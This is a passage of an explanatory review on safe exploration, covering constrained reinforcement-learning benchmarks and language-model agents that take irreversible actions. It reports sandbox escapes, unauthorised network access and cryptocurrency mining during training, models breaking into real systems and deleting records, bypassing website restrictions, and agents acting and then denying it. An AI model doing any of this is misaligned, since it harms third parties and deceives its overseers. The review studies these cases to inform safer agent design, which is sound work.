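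| Circle inside a boundary | 71% | 90% | 42% | 45% |
| Reach with an arm | 49% | 86% | 9% | 61% |
| Walk without stepping on hazards | 109% | 111% | 19% | 39% |
| Walk under a low ceiling | 53% | 93% | 51% | 71% |
| Walk within a speed limit | 45% | 45% | 33% | 35% |
| Walk with some legs off the floor | 92% | 99% | 0% | under 1% |

PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost budget in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, while unconstrained PPO did so in 3. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget only on the easy circling task, where its cost was 25.3.

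In the easy block-pushing task, PPO-Lagrangian lost 59% of the reward, but FOCOPS, another constrained method, lost almost nothing and stayed within the safety limit. Nearly all of PPO-Lagrangian's loss was therefore due to the algorithm, not the safety limit. Under the speed limit, however, every safe method lost more than half the reward, probably because the task rewards moving forward and the limit directly restricts how fast the agent can do so.

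Picking the best method after seeing the results makes the reward lost to safety look somewhat smaller than it would be for someone who had to choose in advance. For example, FOCOPS did best in the block task but earned only 4% of PPO's reward under the easy speed limit.

A limit can't raise the best achievable reward, because an unconstrained agent is free to follow any policy that a constrained agent finds. The figure of 218% therefore means that the unconstrained agent hadn't learned as well. On the hard driving task, one method earned a reward of 53 with a cost of 191, while unconstrained PPO earned 26 at about the same cost, so PPO was clearly far from the best it could have done.

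Tuning can have the same effect. PPO has a setting that limits how far one update can change the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced it from 0.3 to 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian's reward in the easy block task rose from 25 to 81, and its cost stayed within budget. Its reward went from 59% below unconstrained PPO's to 26% above it. But they didn't retune unconstrained PPO in the same way, and the tuning runs were shorter, so the gain doesn't show that the constraint helped.

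The final figures also leave out violations during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far each of four methods exceeded its budget on average over the whole run. P3O, a method that gradually raises its penalty, learned fastest on average but exceeded its budget the most. In the easy speed-limit task, its average excess was more than the budget of 25, although its final cost was 19. PPO-Lagrangian and a variant that adjusts its penalty more smoothly also exceeded the budget during training in that task but finished within it.

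Reward falls faster as the safety limit gets tighter. PPO-Lagrangian lost more reward when the limit fell from 25 to 15 than it gained when the limit rose from 25 to 35. Agents that learned from camera images earned less reward and had more difficulty staying within the limit. In five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, with or without a limit.

Results from small experiments call for caution. On the CRAX benchmark's tasks, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% above and below the average result with three runs, and 22% with five. The surgical-robot and SBSRL race-car tests also had three runs per method, although the CRAX percentages may not apply to them.

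### Trials on real machines

Running an unconstrained agent outside a simulator can be dangerous, so field trials usually compare the learned policy with the starting policy or the existing controller. They tend to report gains. SOOPER's race car, for example, received roughly twice the reward of its starting policy, but that doesn't show how much more it could have received without safety constraints.

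As and colleagues report that methods related to SafeOpt have learned safely from few trials on real systems. Their examples include a 2019 paper by Kirschner and colleagues on tuning a particle accelerator and a 2022 paper on deep brain stimulation. These methods adjust a few settings of an existing controller, and As and colleagues consider them hard to extend to policies with many parameters. The successes are therefore weak evidence about a robot learning a whole behaviour from camera images.

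As and colleagues also list data-centre cooling among the uses of reinforcement learning. A lower energy bill than under the old controller would be a benefit, but it would not measure the cost of the safety limits. An operator could estimate that cost by comparing limits of different strictness in a simulator, or by slightly widening the permitted temperature range and measuring the extra saving.

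### Why results range from large losses to gains

These are some of the main results. Unless the table states otherwise, they describe average performance after training.

| Study | Restriction | Compared with | Reward or success | Violations | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel, Mars | 98% chance of return | No restriction | 2.4 times the information over the run | Unrestricted rover got stuck | 3.6 times the planning time |
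| Eysenbach and colleagues, pushing | Learned ability to reset | Standard training | Same | Half the manual resets | Slower learning |
| Murali and colleagues, Mars | Confidence bounds | SNO-MDP | 0.981 against 0.567 | 0 against 1 while exploring | More measurements |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, block task | Threshold on learned risk | Unconstrained and safe methods | More successes during training | Fewest | Recorded violations |
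| Bharadhwaj and colleagues | Overestimated risk | Unconstrained and safe methods | Similar or better | Far fewer during training | Slower learning under strict limits |
| As and colleagues, small tasks | Worst plausible model | Average model | Lower | None against some during training | Final gap |
| Wendl and colleagues, race car | Switch to safe fallback | Starting policy | About double | Average within budget | Simulator and fallback policy |
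| Vignola and colleagues, race car | Every sampled model | Starting policy | Higher | Average within budget | 25,000 recorded steps |
| Tomilin and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian, easy | Average cost budget | Unconstrained PPO | From 59% lower to 9% higher | Within budget in 7 of 8 tasks | Final gap, partly from tuning |
| Same, hard | Average cost budget | Unconstrained PPO | 49% to 100% lower | Within budget in all 8 tasks | Final gap |

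Much of the variation comes from what happens after a violation. In the Mars, Sokoban, block and conservative-critic experiments, a serious mistake left the agent stuck or ended the episode, so caution left more time to learn. In most CRAX tasks, an agent that drives through a hazard adds to its cost but keeps earning reward, so caution saves it no learning time.

How much reward a robot loses by staying safe also depends on where the reward is, as it did on the rover's open and closed grids. A robot can often drive around a hazard and lose little, but it can't obey a speed limit and still earn the reward for going faster.

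## Whether agents that already know the world still need these limits

The simulated robots in CRAX start out knowing nothing about hazards and learn about them by running into them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that reading a book about tigers is a safer way to learn about them than buying a tiger. An agent built on a large language model has already learned about hazards from human text, which includes many accounts of lost files, broken machines and messages sent to the wrong person. It can explain that deleting a database without a backup is permanent before it has ever deleted one.

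Developers also train such agents by reinforcement learning. They give the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and let it attempt the same task many times. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This is still exploration, but most attempts are variations on sensible behaviour, whereas an untrained robot moves its joints at random.

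One could conclude that safe exploration is a problem for agents that know little about the world, and that it will shrink as agents improve. The Heaven-or-Hell problem arises only when the agent can't tell the two actions apart, and it can sometimes learn the difference by reading. Developers also have commercial reasons to prevent accidents, since few customers will pay for an agent that wipes their data.

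This argument is good for familiar hazards but weaker where the danger depends on local facts. An agent can learn from text that airlines often refuse to restore a cancelled booking, but not whether tomorrow's flight has a free seat. The argument also depends on the agent using what it knows, and on the missing knowledge being about the world rather than about what people want.

### Exploring to gain skill and exploring to learn what is wanted

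An agent can explore to get better at pursuing its goal, or to find out whether it has the right goal. Suppose it trained in small mazes where a green arrow always marked the exit, and it learned to look for green arrows. In a larger maze with the arrow and the exit in different places, it will search the corridors efficiently to find the arrow, and knowing more about mazes will only help it get there faster. Like the CoinRun agent, it has learned the wrong goal, and it has no reason to check whether its designers wanted it to find the exit instead.

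The distinction matters more when the agent has learned how to explore. Epsilon-greedy explores by acting at random, so it is only as dangerous as the agent's surroundings. A trained policy can choose what to investigate, and it will investigate whatever helps with the goal it has learned.

This applies mainly within an episode. Across episodes, the designers' training algorithm still determines how much the agent's attempts vary, and ordinary episodic training does not reward the policy for giving up reward in one episode to benefit later ones. The distinction between the two cases is less clear for an agent that keeps learning while in use.

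An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to investigate it. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. It gains 10 points if the user wants the folder deleted and loses 200 if the user doesn't. Asking loses 1 point and establishes what the user wants. The agent does better by asking whenever it sees more than a 0.5% chance that the user wants to keep the folder. If its estimate is 0.1%, it deletes the folder without asking, and if that estimate is wrong, the agent can't discover the mistake from this calculation.

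An agent with the right uncertainty about its goal would need no separate limit on exploration. But getting that uncertainty right is at least as hard as calibrating a safety estimate. Reading more text may not help, because text describes what people want in general rather than what this user wants today. The agent can learn that by asking, as the agents with mentors do.

In practice, a single action can involve both a mistaken goal and an accident, although it's reasonable to object that these are separate problems and shouldn't share the name "safe exploration". For example, an agent that cancels a flight before finding another needs to know both that the cancellation is final and whether its user would accept an aisle seat.

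### Knowing that an action is final and acting on it

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether agents hold back when they should. They gave 17 language models 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments, with tools for jobs such as cancelling a flight, deleting a file or sending money. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair, but a single changed detail means it should refuse or ask in the other. A model scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores 0, and deciding at random scores at most 25%.

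The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models went ahead in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have, but held back properly in only 59.1% of the others.

Agents held back at a rate of 58.5% on tasks that would change something and 61.8% on tasks that only called for a report. If they used their knowledge of which actions are final, the first rate should be higher. The first group includes changes an agent could undo, so this isn't a pure test of irreversibility.

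In most of the failures that Liu and colleagues traced, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the mistake. Where the problem came to light only during the task, the agent had received the decisive information before going ahead in 74% of failures. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to send $5 million, and only a low balance in the simulated account stopped them. In 2.6% of the runs where it should have held back, the agent acted and then claimed that it hadn't.

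The models were much better at detecting that they couldn't do something than that what the user wanted was unclear. Their average score was 61% when a necessary tool was missing or broken, and 33% when the instructions contradicted each other. One would expect this gap if training on text and tasks mostly provides skill.

These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. In coding tests, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The testers had written the beginning of the model's output for it, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Newer models are also not always better at holding back. In *AgentAbstain*, newer Claude and Gemini models improved at this by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively,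 but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse at it while getting better at acting.

Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tells agents the relevant rule and tests whether they use it. In 60 small invented worlds, an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. The rule is that whatever the agent has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can make the change it needs impossible. DeepSeek Flash rarely read that record, while Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the much older GPT-4o-mini read it in a quarter to three quarters of episodes.

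All of these except GPT-4o-mini played perfectly when reading had no such effect. After reading the wrong record, they almost always gave up on the change or tried it while predicting that it would fail, which suggests that they could work out what they had done. A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes, and the same reminder on every record prevented most of them, but nothing helped GPT-4o-mini. Time travel is an artificial test, but the same thing happens with a one-time link that expires once opened. A safety rule that restricts an agent's changes but lets it read anything would miss both cases.

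In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in grid worlds described in text. They estimated each agent's beliefs about its situation from both its answers and its internal activity, then compared those beliefs with its moves. The agents often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them.

If the knowledge is there, a procedure that brings it to bear before each action should help. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026), the agent follows these steps before any action that changes something:

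1. Predict what the action should achieve.
2. List specific ways in which it could be wrong.
3. Test each one against what the agent has already seen, or by looking further without changing anything.
4. Act only if none of the suspicions survives.

Before cancelling the flight, such an agent would suspect that the next departure is full, and check. Oh and colleagues argue that the more common check, looking for evidence that an action is right, can miss errors because wrong actions often pass it. Their procedure outperformed even methods that gave the model worked examples and extra time to reason, but it can catch only errors that the agent thinks of and can test.

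### Sandboxes that a program can restore

Developers can also make actions reversible without relying on the agent's knowledge. A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent can run programs and change files. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on Alibaba's language-model agent ROME, describes software that creates sandboxes, resets them to their default state and saves their current state. If the agent deletes everything in the sandbox, the software restores the saved copy.

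Write the state of the world as (b, w), where b is the contents of the sandbox and w is everything outside it. Restoring a saved copy b₀ turns

(b, w) into (b₀, w).

Any action that changes only b can be reversed in one step, however destructive it is, so the agent doesn't need to learn a return policy or estimate the probability of return. This is the rollback from *Learning to Undo*, in a setting where rollback is actually available.

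Restoring b does not change w, so it cannot unsend an email. If the boundary has a gap, an action the designers believed would change only b may also change w, and restoring b will not undo that damage. The restore may even remove evidence of the damage if the only logs are inside the sandbox.

Restoring the sandbox doesn't undo what the agent has learned. Suppose a coding agent's score depends only on whether the finished program passes its tests. An agent that deletes the project and rebuilds it then scores as well as one that repairs it carefully. The sandbox makes the deletion harmless during training but gives the agent no reason to avoid it afterwards, when there may be no saved copy.

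Training can weaken good behaviour more directly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained on 80 environments where it could score highly by cheating. In later simulations, it tried to leave its sandbox and attack other systems to complete its tasks. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, misbehaved less. All of them had presumably learned from much the same text, so the knowledge that such attacks do harm wasn't enough to prevent the attacks.

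### When actions reached real systems

ROME is an example from reinforcement learning itself. Alibaba's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers on which the agent was training. The team first suspected an ordinary fault or an outside attacker, but when they compared the firewall's records with the training logs, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

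The agent had tried to reach parts of the internal network, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. According to *Let It Flow*, no prompt had requested any of this and the tasks didn't require it. The paper doesn't give the number of episodes, so it shows that such behaviour can arise during training but not how often. The warning came from a monitor outside the sandbox, as the training curves had shown no sign of the behaviour.

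Anthropic's reports provide evidence on whether a knowledgeable agent needs outside limits, though they concern tests and internal use rather than training, so they are not examples of exploration in the strict sense. Anthropic described four incidents in September 2026, covering seven runs of cybersecurity exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into real systems.

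The models responded to signs that the systems were real in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional target. It deleted some of the company's records.

- An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the systems were real. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck.

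- Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary. Making the evidence clearer in reruns hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

An agent that knows deletion is permanent may still delete a real database if it has concluded that the database is imaginary. Telling an agent that it is in a sandbox may remove its reason to be careful. Anthropic now recommends giving the boundary as an instruction, "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim about the environment that may turn out to be false.

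In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so they might behave better in a real one.

These exercises were also unusual because the models were told to break into something and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's public products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The first three incidents appeared in six of the roughly 141,000 transcripts it scanned, or about one in 24,000. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious as the four. But a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect events this rare.

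An agent's actions can reach the outside world through a connection its designers opened on purpose, as well as through a gap in the boundary. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Restoring a sandbox can't undo what an agent does through such a connection.

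Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds milder cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have, ran commands on a server, and obtained data the site had restricted. Anthropic says the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. But they are more relevant to everyday use because they include tasks such as web research, data collection and filling in forms. In most of them, the agent couldn't finish the task as given and worked around the obstacle when it should have stopped.

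Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The suspension applies to all of these evaluations until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR (2026). This limit works whether or not the model understands what it is doing, provided someone checks that the connection is closed.

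### Whether commercial incentives are enough

Both companies had good commercial reasons to respond and did so. ROME's mining diverted processors from training and exposed Alibaba to legal risk. The team then created training examples in which an agent encounters a hidden security risk and takes a safe route. Their rules for the agent forbid irreversible operations without explicit authorisation.

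But these measures came after the incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It also says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Commercial pressure thus gives developers reason both to prevent accidents and to move faster than their checks allow. If an agent deletes another company's records, that company bears a loss that the agent's developer may never have to pay for.

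### What caution costs these agents

Some of the cost is in tasks that a cautious agent doesn't do. The two best models in *AgentAbstain* had nearly the same overall score but made different trade-offs:

| Model | Went ahead when it should | Held back when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% |

Suppose the agent should decline 10 of every 100 tasks. At these rates, Opus 4.7 would go ahead with about 13 fewer legitimate tasks than Gemini and 1.4 fewer tasks that it should decline, so it would give up about nine legitimate tasks for each failure avoided. That trade is worth making if the typical failure is a lost database, but not if it's a badly formatted report. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't measure what either would lose by being more cautious.

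Confirmation prompts take up human time. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes a day, two of them harmful, and a person needs 20 seconds to check each change and catches nine in ten of the harmful ones. Checking everything takes 67 minutes and leaves 0.2 harmful changes a day. If the agent asks only about the 20 changes it considers risky, checking takes under 7 minutes. But if those 20 include only 60% of the harmful changes, about 0.9 a day go uncaught. A fixed rule, such as asking before every payment or deletion, falls between these two approaches and doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

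Anthropic's figures for isolation are in time and staff. After the July incidents, it paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. Earlier in the year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Because that effort began before the incidents and covered much more than sandboxes, it doesn't measure the staff needed for isolation. These figures also don't show whether isolated agents learn less or complete fewer tasks.

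Ordinary benchmarks are of little help in judging whether the ability to undo actions is worth the extra steps it takes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, points out that none of the benchmarks it discusses scores whether an agent recorded a way to reverse its action. If two agents complete the same payment and only one can trace and reverse it later, both get full marks. An agent that takes extra steps to make its actions reversible can therefore look slower on these benchmarks and get no credit for the damage it could repair.
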